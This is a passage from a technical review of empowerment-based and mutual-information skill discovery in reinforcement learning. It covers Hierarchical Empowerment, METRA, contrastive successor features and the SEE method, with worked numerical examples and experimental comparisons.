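These methods are now mainly of historical interest and serve as baselines for newer ones. Andrew Levy and colleagues designed *Hierarchical Empowerment* in 2023 because they thought the discriminator reward was too weak when skills overlap. At first all skills visit the same states near the start, so the rewards hardly differ. The policy then hardly changes and gives the discriminator nothing new to recognize. The corridor agent above had this problem with its incentive of 0.29 bits. When Levy and colleagues ran DIAYN with continuous labels, the discriminator's guesses did not narrow over time.

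They replaced the learned discriminator with a fixed one. The skill label z becomes a goal, such as a place on the floor, and q is a bell curve of fixed width σ, centred on the place where the agent ends up. Jongwook Choi and colleagues had pointed out in 2021 that this still gives a lower bound, since the proof works for any q. Apart from a constant, the reward in nats is

r = −d²/(2σ²),

where d is the distance between the goal and the agent. With σ = 0.4, the value used to train the ant's lowest level, ending 4 units from the goal costs 50 nats and ending 3 units away costs 28. The agent therefore gets a strong incentive to move towards its goal even if every other skill still ends in the same place.

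A fixed discriminator does not determine which goals to use. If they come from too small a region, the agent learns fewer skills than it could. If the region is too large, the agent cannot reach many of the goals and responds to those in much the same way. In *Hierarchical Empowerment*, the agent learns the region. A second network outputs the centre and width of a box around the current state, and the agent draws its goals uniformly from the box. Training alternates between practising goals in and near the box and adjusting the box to what the agent can now reach.

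The bound determines the size of the box. Doubling one side of the box adds 1 bit to H(Z), but goals that the agent can't reach lower the average of log q. Suppose a robot on a line can reach any point within 10 units and goes as close as it can to any goal beyond that. With σ = 1.75, the value used for adjusting the ant's smallest box, the bound is highest when the box extends about 12.6 units each way. The robot therefore keeps practising on some goals just outside its reach. If practice extends that reach, the best box grows too.

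### Stacked levels

Reinforcement learning works poorly over long sequences of decisions, so the 2023 method splits them into short ones. At the lowest level, the ant gets up to 20 motor commands to reach a nearby goal. The second level chooses up to ten such goals in a row to reach a more distant one, and the third level chooses up to ten of those more distant goals. Each goal must lie inside the box that the level below has learned. Together, the three levels allow up to 2,000 motor commands (20 × 10 × 10), although no policy makes more than 20 decisions in a row.

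In the largest test, the agent had to reach targets anywhere in a square with sides of 800 units. A further policy learned to reach them by choosing up to ten goals for the highest skill level. The furthest targets took more than 13 minutes of walking. A comparison agent had two skill levels, whose limits of 50 and 40 decisions also allowed 2,000 motor commands. Over four training runs with 400 targets each, the agent with three skill levels got closer to the targets. Because both agents had the same number of commands available, this is good evidence that the extra level itself helped.

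The comparison with earlier work is less secure. *Hierarchical Empowerment* reports that its agent's skills cover 40,000 times the area covered by DIAYN's ant (4 × 4 units) and about 700 times that covered by DADS (30 × 30 units). But 4 × 4 is the size of the square on which Eysenbach and colleagues placed their waypoints, so it measures the task, not how far their skills could go. The DADS figure comes from published results too, and those skills covered only part of the 30 × 30 square. The newer agent also had far more time, and its designers specified body position as the feature that mattered.

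Area also overstates the number of distinct skills, because precision fell as the distances grew. In the large square, the agent only had to come within 9.6 units of a target. About 1,700 circles of that radius fit in the square when arranged in rows, which corresponds to less than 11 bits.

A more informative test compared the methods directly on a smaller scale. In a 40 × 40 square, an agent with one skill level learned to reach the targets, while DIAYN, DADS and a related method called HIDIO all failed. The same happened with the half cheetah on a shorter track. These failures are consistent with DIAYN's own results, since reaching any point in a large area is a much stricter test than visiting five waypoints close together.

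The box is also the method's main weakness. In a maze, the places just outside the box may be behind a wall, and the box then stops growing even if the agent could reach places farther away. The problem is worse with images, because almost every combination of pixel values in a box is a picture the agent can never produce. The method also needs a model of the environment's transitions to train its higher levels.

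### A discriminator that knows the policy

Many other researchers concluded that the objective itself was the problem. Some added exploration bonuses to the mutual information, and others replaced it. METRA, for example, uses a measure of distance. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, argue instead that the earlier methods used too loose a bound on mutual information. The discriminators in those methods learned to recognize the skills of the current policy, but the agent also used them to judge changes to that policy.

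Suppose an agent has two skills that both end in room 1, and it has never visited room 2. The discriminator gives each skill a probability of ½ in either room. Sending one of the skills to room 2 would raise the mutual information from zero to 1 bit. But the reward in room 2 is log₂ ½ − log₂ ½ = 0 bits, the same as in room 1, so the agent has no reason to go there. The reward in room 2 would rise only after the agent had gone there often enough to retrain the discriminator.

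Levy and colleagues therefore give the discriminator the parameters of the policy it evaluates, so that it can learn how recognizable the skills of a changed policy would be. The agent treats a complete set of parameters as one action, and its reward is the resulting bound on the mutual information. Even their small policy networks have between 392 and 776 parameters, which is hard for one discriminator to process, so Levy and colleagues train a separate discriminator for each parameter. Each discriminator learns the effect of changing its parameter while the others stay the same. The agent then combines the results to update the whole policy.

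They tested this in small simulated rooms with skills of seven actions. In some tests the agent received its position, and in others an image of 32 × 32 pixels. The table gives the estimated mutual information in nats, and its third column is for a version whose discriminator didn't receive the policy's parameters:

| Environment | Full method | Without policy parameters | Variational Intrinsic Control | DIAYN |
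| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room, position given | 8.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.4 |
| Room, image | 5.7 | 2.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Crossing hallways, image | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Pushing an object, image | 6.4 | 2.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

In the first room, the full method reached an effective number of nearly 3,000 skills, compared with about 60 for Variational Intrinsic Control. Contrastive successor features, a more recent method, scored −0.4 nats there. The third column is the best evidence for Levy and colleagues' explanation, because the method it shows differs from the full method only in what the discriminator receives. That change accounts for a difference of 2.5 to 3.9 nats.

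DIAYN's scores need more caution because they are lower bounds. A negative score means that the discriminator did worse than an even guess, not that the skills carried no information. The table also scores skills by where they end, while DIAYN trains them to be recognizable throughout.

An agent that sees images also has to learn a compact code for them. Levy and colleagues train the code and the skills on the same objective. If the top left and bottom right corners of a room had the same code, the agent would have to use the same set of skills in both, and many of those skills would run it into a wall. Giving the corners different codes allows more distinct skills. In the room with images, a fixed random code gave 2.4 nats, compared with 5.7 for the learned one.

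The method has no stacked levels, and Levy and colleagues did not test it on the ant, partly because training hundreds of discriminators in parallel takes a lot of computation. It also assumes that the agent already has a model of the environment. The same researchers had worked on that problem a year earlier in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024). That algorithm needs a model that predicts only a compact code for the next observation, but the researchers have not yet combined it with the discriminators that are given the policy.

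## What agents rewarded for distinct skills explore

An agent rewarded for making its skills distinguishable can often earn the maximum reward while exploring very little. If it chooses evenly among K skills, both the mutual information between skill and state and the discriminator reward for any single step are at most log₂ K. An agent with 16 skills reaches the 4-bit maximum once the discriminator can identify each skill with certainty. After that, travelling further or making the skills more different doesn't increase the reward.

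### Equal information, unequal coverage

A hypothetical four-legged robot stands on a floor marked in one-metre squares, with sensors that report its position and joint angles precisely. It could learn either of two sets of 16 skills. In the first set, it stays in place and holds one knee at a different angle for each skill, in steps of two degrees. In the second, it walks 20 metres in one of 16 evenly spaced directions and stops.

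| | Knee angles | Walks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information between skill and final state | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Distance between the end points of neighbouring skills | 0 metres | 7.8 metres |
| Squares that the robot's centre passes through | 1 | about 330 |

Walking is also riskier. If one walk in ten ended in a fall too close to the start to tell which direction the robot had chosen, the walks would carry only 3.6 bits. The robot would score higher by standing still and bending its knee.

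Adding labels raises the log₂ K limit on information, but the agent can still use them all on different postures. Six joints with four recognizable angles each allow 4,096 postures, or 12 bits. Continuous labels remove the limit but don't make distance matter. As Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) point out in *METRA*, mutual information does not change when all distances are rescaled. Without noise, skills that spread over a square metre can carry as much information as skills that spread over a square kilometre.

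The reward can also make unfamiliar places unattractive. In 2020, Víctor Campos and colleagues compared the rewards for a state on which the discriminator is well trained and a state new to it, a calculation that Božić and colleagues repeat. With 50 skills, the reward is the full 5.64 bits in the familiar state and zero in the new one, provided that the discriminator assigns every skill the same probability there. Campos and colleagues found that such agents failed to leave the first room of a maze. The agents moved about much as a random policy would and divided the room's states among their skills.

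### The comparative study of 2022

Aubret and colleagues had raised a related objection in their 2019 survey. If skills are always chosen uniformly at random, training can only make the states that different skills visit more different. They doubted that this would produce meaningful behaviour unless failure leads to states that look alike.

Božić and colleagues tested both criticisms by reimplementing DIAYN with its original settings and 50 skills. Most of the skills solved the tasks with the cart and pole, the car in the valley and the one-legged hopper, in various ways. With some skills the hopper strode forward, while with others it hopped backwards or tiptoed in place.

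On the half cheetah, the agent learned nothing of this kind in any of its 50 skills. The robot held a pose for whole episodes, sometimes on its back, where it could hardly move. It got into these poses by nose-diving or flipping over, which an untrained policy can do by accident. The discriminator's error was still low, so the agent had succeeded by its training objective.

The difference comes from what happens after a fall. A fall ends the episode at once for the hopper and the pole, and their fallen states look much the same whatever the skill, so these agents have to stay up for their skills to be told apart. The half cheetah's episode continues after a fall, and its state consists of 17 numbers, so it can lie in many distinguishable positions.

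This result shows that a discriminator can be nearly perfect even when the skills are useless. It doesn't prove that the method must fail on this robot, because Eysenbach and colleagues reported running and flipping with the same one. The experiments in *METRA* support the explanation. Park and colleagues did not let episodes end early, and their DIAYN runs covered little ground with either the half cheetah or the ant.

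Božić and colleagues disagree with Campos and colleagues about the cause. They regard the rewards of 5.64 and zero bits as correct, because an empowered agent should visit states where it can recognize its own influence and be indifferent to states it has never seen. They blame both the fixed skill distribution and the practice of keeping one skill for a whole episode. If the cheetah had to start a new skill while lying on its back, the new skills would be hard to tell apart and the reward would fall. They recommend returning to the objective of Variational Intrinsic Control but did not test this either.

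### Skills that reach far in time

Park and colleagues changed the objective instead. Mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual distribution of skills and states, p(s,z), and p(s)p(z), the distribution that would hold if the skill had no effect on the state. METRA (Metric-Aware Abstraction) replaces this divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a probability p over a distance d takes p × d effort.

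If two equally likely skills end x metres to the left and right of the start, the mutual information between skill and final state is 1 bit for any x above zero. The Wasserstein measure is the average distance that probability has to move to turn p(s,z) into p(s)p(z). If only the states can move, half the probability of each skill has to go to the opposite end, 2x metres away, so the average is x metres. Skills that end 100 metres from the start instead of 1 therefore have a Wasserstein measure 100 times as large, but their mutual information is still 1 bit.

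An agent cannot compute this cost directly, so Park and colleagues derive a reward from it in four steps.

1. A theorem by Kantorovich and Rubinstein replaces the search for the cheapest move with a search for a score f(s,z). The score should be high on average when a state is paired with the skill that led to it, and low when it is paired with an unrelated skill. It may change by at most 1 per unit of distance.
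2. They write the score as φ(s)·ψ(z), where φ and ψ turn the state and the skill into lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. With long enough lists, this form can represent any score.
3. They consider only the last state of an episode and simplify ψ(z) to z. If the labels average to zero, the term for unrelated skills vanishes, and the agent has to maximize the average of φ(s_T)·z.
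4. They split the journey into its steps, which gives a reward at each one:

r = (φ(s') − φ(s))·z.

The method still needs a way to measure distance. Pixel differences are a poor measure of how far apart two places are, so Park and colleagues use temporal distance, the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. The limit on the score then becomes a limit on φ, which can change by at most 1 between states one step apart.

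Under METRA, if z is (1, 0) and a step changes φ by (0.8, 0.3), the reward is 0.8, and 200 such steps earn 160. A robot that bends its knee in three steps and then holds the pose earns at most 3, no matter how long it stays there. DIAYN could give the same pose a reward of 4 bits at every step. The maximum total reward under METRA therefore depends on the length of the episode rather than on the number of skills.

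φ has only a few dimensions, so it cannot represent everything about the state, and it works best when it represents the directions in which the agent can travel longest. For an ant, those are directions across the floor rather than changes in leg pose. Park and colleagues compare this with principal component analysis, which summarizes data by the directions in which they vary most, and prove the two equivalent under some simplifying assumptions.

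During training, the agent alternates between improving φ, adjusting a penalty that enforces the limit, and improving the policy with soft actor-critic. Park and colleagues compared the result with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots, mostly over eight runs. The ant and half cheetah received their states as numbers, while the quadruped, humanoid and kitchen robot received only 64 × 64 pixel images. METRA had the best coverage in most of these environments, and it was the only method that learned to make the quadruped or the humanoid move around. The image tests did not include DADS because predicting whole images required too much computation.

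Some of this success depends on the test. For the walking robots, coverage means how much of the floor they reach, and temporal distance in an open space tends to reflect position on the floor. The image environments also had coloured floors so that the agent could infer its location.

METRA can undervalue movements that are hard to reverse. Distance in φ is the same in both directions, so it cannot exceed the shorter of the two temporal distances. If a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 50 to climb back, the two places can be at most 1 apart in φ. Park and colleagues suggest using an asymmetric distance instead. Simplifying ψ(z) to z also restricts the agent to moving in a straight line through φ, which may leave out some skills.

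### Does METRA still maximize mutual information?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, accept that METRA works but not the reason its designers give. "MISL" stands for mutual information skill learning. They start from a lower bound on the information that a step from s to s' carries about the skill. With Δ = φ(s') − φ(s), the bound in nats is

I(S,S';Z) ≥ E[Δ·z] − E[ln E_z' e^(Δ·z')],

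where z is the skill the agent followed and z' is a skill drawn at random. The first term rises when steps point in the direction of their own skill. The second lowers the bound when steps also match unrelated skills. Training on such a comparison between matched and unmatched pairs is known as contrastive learning.

METRA's objective for φ has the same first term but replaces the second with a penalty on the squared length of Δ. Zheng and colleagues show that this penalty approximates the second term. With skills drawn evenly from a circle and a step of length 1, the exact second term is 0.236 nats and the approximation is 0.25. They also replaced METRA's objective for φ with the contrastive bound, and the ant covered as much ground as before.

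They also found a weakness in the Wasserstein account. The theory requires every step to have length at most 1 in φ, but METRA uses one penalty for all steps, which controls only their average. After 20 million steps of training on the ant, the average squared length was 0.988, but individual values were spread out. Distances in φ therefore lack the strict link to temporal distance that the derivation assumes.

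The policy is another matter. Its reward, Δ·z, is only the first term of the bound. Zheng and colleagues call the missing term an "anti-exploration" term, and a small calculation shows why it might be one. Take a step in exactly the direction of its skill, again on a circle:

| Length of step in φ | First term only | Full bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.06 |

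With the full bound, the reward for longer steps grows only logarithmically. The first term alone keeps growing in proportion. Zheng and colleagues prove that METRA's policy objective is a lower bound on

I(S,S';Z) − I(S,S';Δ),

the information that a step carries about the skill, minus the information that Δ carries about the step. They interpret this as mutual information plus an exploration bonus.

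METRA learns its representation by approximately maximizing a bound on mutual information, but it trains its policy to maximize something else. Park and colleagues were right, in practice, not to train the policy on the full bound. The best evidence comes from their critics, Zheng and colleagues, who found that a policy trained that way failed to discover skills.

The paper's own algorithm, contrastive successor features, applies both lessons. It trains φ on the contrastive bound, with a weight of 5 on the second term, and rewards the policy with Δ·z. Because this reward is a simple product, a network can predict the discounted sum of all future changes Δ as a list of numbers ψ(s,a,z), called the successor features, and the policy is trained to choose actions that make ψ·z large. The algorithm does not need to adjust a penalty separately, as METRA does.

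Over ten runs on METRA's five robots and a sixth, the new method performed about as well as METRA overall, better on some tasks and worse on others. When Zheng and colleagues tried three alternatives to the product of Δ and z in the score, coverage collapsed with each, so the geometry that makes the agent travel still matters even though the objective has a new name. The method also scored poorly on Levy and colleagues' estimate of information, which shows that good coverage doesn't guarantee high information.

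### Successors in 2026

Newer methods mostly keep METRA's idea of distance and add other structure. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) uses symmetry. An ant that has turned by 90 degrees faces the same problem, so its skills should turn with it. To measure coverage, the researchers drew 48 skills at random and counted the grid cells that the ant visited within a 60 × 60 unit square. The method covered more than METRA and needed less experience, both with the ant and with a quadruped that received images as input.

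*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) gives the policy a learned code ℓ in place of the raw state. In METRA, φ captures where the agent is in its environment, but a good way of walking should work anywhere. The method therefore trains ℓ to maximize I(ℓ;s) − I(ℓ;φ(s)), so that ℓ keeps the information about the state that φ leaves out.

Other researchers change how they measure distance. *COLLIE* (2026) lists ordinary distance in space, a distance that is larger for rarely visited states, and a classifier's prediction of what a person wants explored. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), agents learn by playing competitive games against each other. The games determine which behaviours are worth having, and mutual information is used only to sort them into a set of skills that a human player can select.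 The same paper reviews five methods built around mutual information and the additional source of structure in each, such as recordings of human motion or task rewards.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) drops the separate exploration phase. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns skills while pursuing a task, so the choices it makes for the task determine which experience it learns from.

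### Which variables should count

All these methods need a way to decide which differences matter, because an agent can get a lot of information from controlling something trivial. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes an agent that fixates on a switch with many settings, and another that writes random symbols in a notebook. If the notebook agent writes one of 26 letters at each of ten steps, it gets about 47 bits, while an agent that could walk to any of a million places would get about 20.

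Temporal distance helps against the switch if every setting is one step away, since the settings are close together. It is less useful against a tally counter, because a count of 400 takes 400 presses and so is as far from zero as a place 400 steps away.

Belikov thinks every reward based on information has this problem, and that it probably can't be solved within the agent. He proposes limiting the agent's energy instead, so that each action uses some up. When its energy ran low, the agent's movements would become unreliable, which would lower its empowerment, and it would have to leave the switch to recharge. This experiment is only planned, and the agent might just return to the switch after every recharge.

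Bastankhah and colleagues address a different kind of irrelevance, variables that the agent cannot influence. They divide the state into three parts. For a sailing boat, the controllable part y would be the boat's position. The wind, w, is beyond the sailor's control but affects where the boat can go. The colour of a distant flag, e, changes by itself and affects nothing. In symbols,

p(s'|s,a) = p(y'|y,w,a) p(w'|w) p(e'|e).

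They prove that some optimal set of skills ignores e. The later value of e carries no information about the skill, because no action affects e. Reacting to e doesn't help either, since a policy that ignores e can produce any distribution over the other variables that a policy reacting to it can. Other optimal skills may still depend on e, so the proof that agents learn to ignore it also assumes that, among equally good policies, the agent uses one that depends as little as possible on the state.

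A discriminator that predicts the skill from a starting state and a later state learns two different codes. The forward code of the starting state describes what the agent can do from there, and the backward code of the later state describes how the agent could have got there. Suppose a door is open or locked at random when the agent arrives. Both situations have the same backward code because the same behaviour leads to them, but their forward codes differ because an open door gives the agent more options. METRA and contrastive successor features use one code for both purposes. In a small example where two later states offered the same future but revealed different skills, forcing their backward codes to be equal reduced empowerment from 0.69 nats to zero.

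For their larger tests, Bastankhah and colleagues added noise that changed gradually over time and had no effect on anything else. They added 5 extra numbers for a point in a maze, 10 for the ant and a patch of 10 × 10 pixels for the kitchen robot. They then varied one input at a time and measured how much the learned code changed. It responded at least roughly 1,000 times more strongly to the relevant inputs than to the noise. This remained true in the maze when they made the networks much larger, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why the code left out the noise. A linear formula could also recover the point's position from the code almost perfectly.

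The experiments used METRA, which Bastankhah and colleagues treat as equivalent to a mutual information method. Since METRA's policy leaves out a term of the bound, the results are good evidence about METRA but weaker evidence about empowerment itself. The two codes together can also miss variables that matter for control. Bastankhah and colleagues rule this out only for an objective with a fixed number of steps, when the relevant variables change deterministically and any two of their values can be reached from some common starting point.

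Ignoring what an agent can't control doesn't solve the problem of the notebook. An agent that represented everything it could control would still represent the notebook's letters and the cheetah's poses, because both are fully controllable.

### Novelty and varied paths

Agents rewarded for novelty, meaning for reaching states they have rarely visited or cannot yet predict, get stuck for a different reason. Park and colleagues compared METRA with five novelty methods and counted every place that an agent had visited at any time during training, a measure that favours agents that keep moving to new places. The novelty methods did reasonably well in the kitchen but failed to explore the whole floor with the ant or the humanoid. Their behaviour looked chaotic, because a robot with many joints can always find a combination of angles that it hasn't tried. An agent rewarded for distinct skills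 needs new poses only to tell its skills apart and can stop looking once it has enough, whereas an agent rewarded for novelty may keep searching for them indefinitely.

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents should follow as many different paths of actions and states as possible. At each step their agent earns

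α H(A|s) + β H(S'|s,A),

where α and β are weights. One-step empowerment is H(S'|s) − H(S'|s,A), so it subtracts the unpredictability that this reward adds when β is positive. The path-seeking agent also values the future through a discount factor. It avoids death without a separate reward for survival, because a dead agent has no more paths to follow.

They compared the two principles in a world of four rooms, each with food in one corner. The agent could move to any neighbouring cell or stay put, used one unit of energy per step and died when its energy ran out. With β = 0, the path-seeking agent stored up energy and travelled through all four rooms. An agent that always moved towards higher five-step empowerment stayed in the middle of a room, where it could reach many cells, until its energy ran low, then returned to the food, and repeated this cycle indefinitely. On a cart with a pole,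 the empowered agent again kept the pole nearly upright, while the path-seeking agent swung it from side to side.

The empowered agent here chose among fixed action sequences and moved to the place with the most options. It had no learned skills, so METRA or DIAYN might behave differently in the same rooms. But it shows how an agent can value having many options and use very few of them. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues measured success by the variety of behaviour, which their own agent maximizes.

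They also made one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did. An agent has no empowerment there until chance brings it near the exit. When β was above zero, the room's randomness could attract the path-seeking agent. The agent spent less time there when it looked further ahead, because it could not reliably get food while its actions had no effect.

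## Whether learning skills raises empowerment

The empowered agent in the four rooms looked for a good place to be and learned no skills. DIAYN and METRA instead train skills from wherever an episode begins and never look for a better starting place. Researchers have linked both activities to empowerment, often without distinguishing them. For example, the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces empowerment as a motive for seeking states that offer more control, and a few lines later presents skill learning as a use of the same idea. Whether learning skills raises an agent's empowerment depends on which of three quantities "empowerment" refers to.

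### Three quantities

In his doctoral thesis, Capdepuy (2011), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, distinguished the information an agent could send into its future from the information it does send with the controller it has. Ji and colleagues credit him with this distinction and call the two quantities potential and effective empowerment. Between them lies the capacity of the skills that the agent has learned so far. For a skill policy π and a starting state s:

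- Effective empowerment is I(Z;S₊|s) when the agent picks its skills uniformly.
- The capacity of the repertoire is the largest I(Z;S₊|s) over all skill distributions p(z), with π held fixed.
- Potential empowerment is the largest I(Z;S₊|s) over all skill distributions and all policies.

Effective empowerment therefore never exceeds the capacity of the repertoire, which never exceeds potential empowerment.

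Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiker on a mountain, and we can add numbers to their example. Suppose seven trails lead from the summit to seven villages, and the hiker can also camp at the top, so she has eight places to spend the night. She has eight plans and picks one at random. At first she knows none of the trails, so all eight plans end with her camping. Later, three plans each take her down a different trail, and the other five still end at the camp. Finally, she has one plan for each of the eight places.

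| Trails learned | Effective empowerment | Capacity of the repertoire | Potential empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Three | 1.55 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| All seven | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The potential empowerment is 3 bits throughout because the mountain has the same trails whether or not the hiker knows them. Belikov makes this point about agents in general. Potential empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics and the available actions, and it is already a maximum, so changing the policy cannot increase it. Training can only bring the agent's information closer to that maximum, or lead the agent to states where the maximum is higher.

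Training can also move effective empowerment and the capacity of the repertoire in opposite directions. The earlier agent has 100 skills, 99 of which lead to one room and the last to another, so its effective empowerment is 0.08 bits and the capacity of its repertoire is 1 bit. Suppose that after further training it has 50 skills for each room, and each skill reaches its intended room nine times out of ten. Effective empowerment rises to 0.53 bits, while capacity falls to 0.53 bits because the agent no longer has a perfectly reliable skill for either room.

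### What the 2019 argument supports

Aubret and colleagues' 2019 argument is about effective empowerment, because it concerns the information that the agent's own skills carry under a uniform choice. It also supports a weaker claim about the capacity of the repertoire. At the start of training, the skills are indistinguishable, so their capacity is zero. Once a uniform choice among them carries some information, their capacity must be at least that large, so it has risen. It need not rise at every stage, as the 100 skills show.

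The argument doesn't support a rise in potential empowerment. Aubret and colleagues write that an agent that can't distinguish its options behaves "as if" it had no control over its environment. That wording fits the untrained hiker, who has seven trails in front of her but can't choose among them. Their phrase about increasing "overall" empowerment would be wrong if it meant the potential empowerment of her current state.

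A theorem in *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim that training raises effective empowerment. It is adapted from the work of Gregor and colleagues, and its proof covers one round of training from a fixed starting state.

1. The agent fits its discriminator exactly to its current skills. The discriminator's lower bound then equals the mutual information of those skills.
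2. The agent keeps the discriminator fixed and improves its policy on the discriminator's reward. The bound rises or stays the same.
3. The agent fits the discriminator to the new skills. The bound again rises or stays the same, and it now equals the mutual information of the new skills.

The mutual information after the round is therefore at least as high as before. The proof requires an exact discriminator and an exact policy improvement. Ji, Lin and colleagues point out that neural networks provide neither, so effective empowerment can still fall during real training.

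### When learning raises the potential itself

Capdepuy lists three ways an agent can increase its potential empowerment: changing its sensors and actuators, moving to a better state, or acquiring a "context", his term for information about the environment that the agent has before it acts. Acquiring a context is a kind of learning, and it can raise potential empowerment without the agent moving.

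A stairwell lamp has one switch at the top and one at the bottom, and it is on when both switches point the same way. An agent at the top can't see the lower switch, which is up or down with equal probability. The lamp is on half the time whichever position the agent chooses, so the agent's empowerment over it is zero. If the agent remembers how it left the lower switch, its empowerment is 1 bit.

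Capdepuy tested this in an 8 × 8 grid with an agent that could sense only whether there was a wall on each side of it, so most cells looked the same. He let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps, then searched for a memory with six internal states that would make its actions more informative. The best memory tracked roughly where the agent was in the grid. It raised one-step empowerment from 0.25 to 0.42 bits, although the grid, the sensors and the moves had not changed.

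This is consistent with Belikov's point. Capdepuy's potential empowerment depends on the information available to the agent's controller, not on what the agent chooses to do. The hiker's potential was fixed because she could already see the full state. An agent with limited senses can raise its potential by learning to remember, but this is different from learning skills that an observer can tell apart.

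### One policy to find good states and another to use them

To move to a better state, an agent must estimate the potential empowerment there. Ji, Lin and colleagues get this estimate from skills. Their method, SEE ("Skills Estimate Empowerment"), trains two policies. The skill policy learns behaviours that the discriminator can distinguish, much as in earlier methods. The potential policy receives the estimated empowerment of each state as its reward, so it learns to go where the agent's skills would carry the most information and to stay there.

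The estimate for a state s₀ is

V(s₀) = E[log₂ q(z|s₀,s₊) − log₂ p(z)],

where E is the average over the skills the agent might start from s₀ and the states they would lead to. The method rests on the inequalities

V(s₀) ≤ I(Z;S₊|s₀) ≤ E(s₀),

with the potential empowerment of s₀ on the right. The left-hand gap closes when the discriminator is exact, and the right-hand gap closes when the skills are the best possible. Take the hiker who has learned three trails. Suppose the discriminator makes the right guess about the camp, giving each of its five plans a probability of 0.2, but gives the correct plan a probability of only 0.8 when it sees her in a village. The estimate is then 1.43 bits, the effective empowerment is 1.55 bits and the potential is 3 bits.

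Training skills from every possible state would take too long, so the agent practises them only from states it reaches by following the potential policy. Each training episode has two stages, followed by updates to the networks.

1. The agent follows the potential policy for 100 steps and notes the state s₀ it has reached.
2. It draws a skill at random and follows it for the rest of the episode, which is 300 steps in the robot experiments and up to 900 in the game described below.
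3. The discriminator learns to recognize the skill from s₀ and a later state.
4. The skill policy learns from the discriminator's reward.
5. The agent draws eight random skills for each state, averages the rewards it expects from them, and uses the average to train the potential policy.

The discriminator is based on contrastive successor features, but it compares states separated by a random number of steps instead of one. Leaving the "anti-exploration" term out of the skill reward encourages exploration, but without that term the estimate isn't a lower bound on empowerment. Ji, Lin and colleagues therefore omit it for the first 30 per cent of training, increase its weight steadily over the next 50 per cent, and use it in full for the last 20 per cent.

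A lower bound can rank two states in the wrong order. Suppose the hiker knows all four paths at a crossroads below the summit. The estimate there can reach 2 bits, which is also the potential. At the summit the potential is 3 bits, but the estimate is at most 1.55 bits until she learns more trails. A potential policy that followed the estimates would keep her at the crossroads, so she would get no further practice at the summit. Early exploration makes this less likely, but the inequalities do not rule it out.

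### An ant, a ball and three cubes

Ji, Lin and colleagues tested the method on three robot tasks and a game. For each, they chose which variables the discriminator received, and therefore which differences counted towards empowerment. The two policies still received the full observation.

| Environment | What counts towards empowerment | What the potential policy does | What the skills do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
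| Ant | All 42 numbers in the state | Walks to the middle of the arena and stays | Spread out across the arena |
| Ant with a ball | The ball's position | Walks up to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| Gripper with three cubes | The cubes' positions | Moves behind the cubes and waits | Knock them in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic | The agent's inventory | Gathers materials and makes tools | Build, mine and make more tools |

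The first two rows describe the same simulated ant in the same walled arena with a ball. The ant has no special reason to go near the ball when everything in the state counts, but when only the ball counts, it must reach the ball before any skill can have a recognizable effect. The ant started four fifths of the way from its usual corner to the ball, which made this second task easier. The gripper had further to go, because it started at the edge of the play area, well away from the cubes in the corner.

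The two comparison methods, VIM and LatentGCE, were earlier ways of training an agent to seek states of high potential empowerment. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende introduced VIM in 2015. LatentGCE, by Ruihan Zhao and colleagues, learns a simplified model of the environment whose channel capacity has an exact formula. Both methods measure open-loop empowerment.

Neither method did well. In the first ant task, both agents barely moved. In the second, they did not consistently get close to the ball, and LatentGCE's agent sometimes kicked it into a corner, where the agent could do little with it. Both methods disturbed the cubes but did not keep the gripper near them. Ji, Lin and colleagues used five training runs for SEE and LatentGCE and three for VIM, and tested the results in 128 randomized environments.

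These results show that SEE works on these tasks, but they are weaker evidence of how much it improves on the older methods. Neither older method had complete public code, so Ji, Lin and colleagues wrote their own versions. They tested these on a pendulum and a ball in a box, where LatentGCE found the states of high empowerment and VIM did not, as Zhao and colleagues had also reported. VIM's training was unstable on the larger tasks too, and Ji, Lin and colleagues shortened its action sequences to 30 steps, compared with 100 for LatentGCE.

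Comparing SEE with a version that lacks the switch in the middle of each episode is more informative. This version trained both policies from the usual starting state, using a quarter of the episodes for the potential policy and the rest for the skills. It learned reasonable skills in the starting state, but its potential policy did not reach the middle of the arena and did not consistently reach the cubes. We would expect this if the agent can only judge a distant state by practising skills in it.

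### A survival game

Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game in the style of *Minecraft*. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights enemies, and can see only part of the world. SEE's agent received 1,345 numbers describing what it could see and chose among 17 actions. The game has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to making an iron sword. According to *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023), a standard learning agent can unlock all but four: defeating a zombie, collecting a diamond, and making an iron pickaxe and an iron sword.

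SEE's agent unlocked an average of 7 to 8 achievements per episode over five training runs, without a reward for any of them. The best earlier result for a method with only intrinsic rewards was about 5.5, achieved by C-TeC. Faisal Mohamed and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SEE, introduced C-TeC in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), where it did better than three established exploration methods and an agent that acted at random. C-TeC's score is the sum of the success rates of all the achievements, which equals the average number unlocked per episode, so the two scores measure the same thing.

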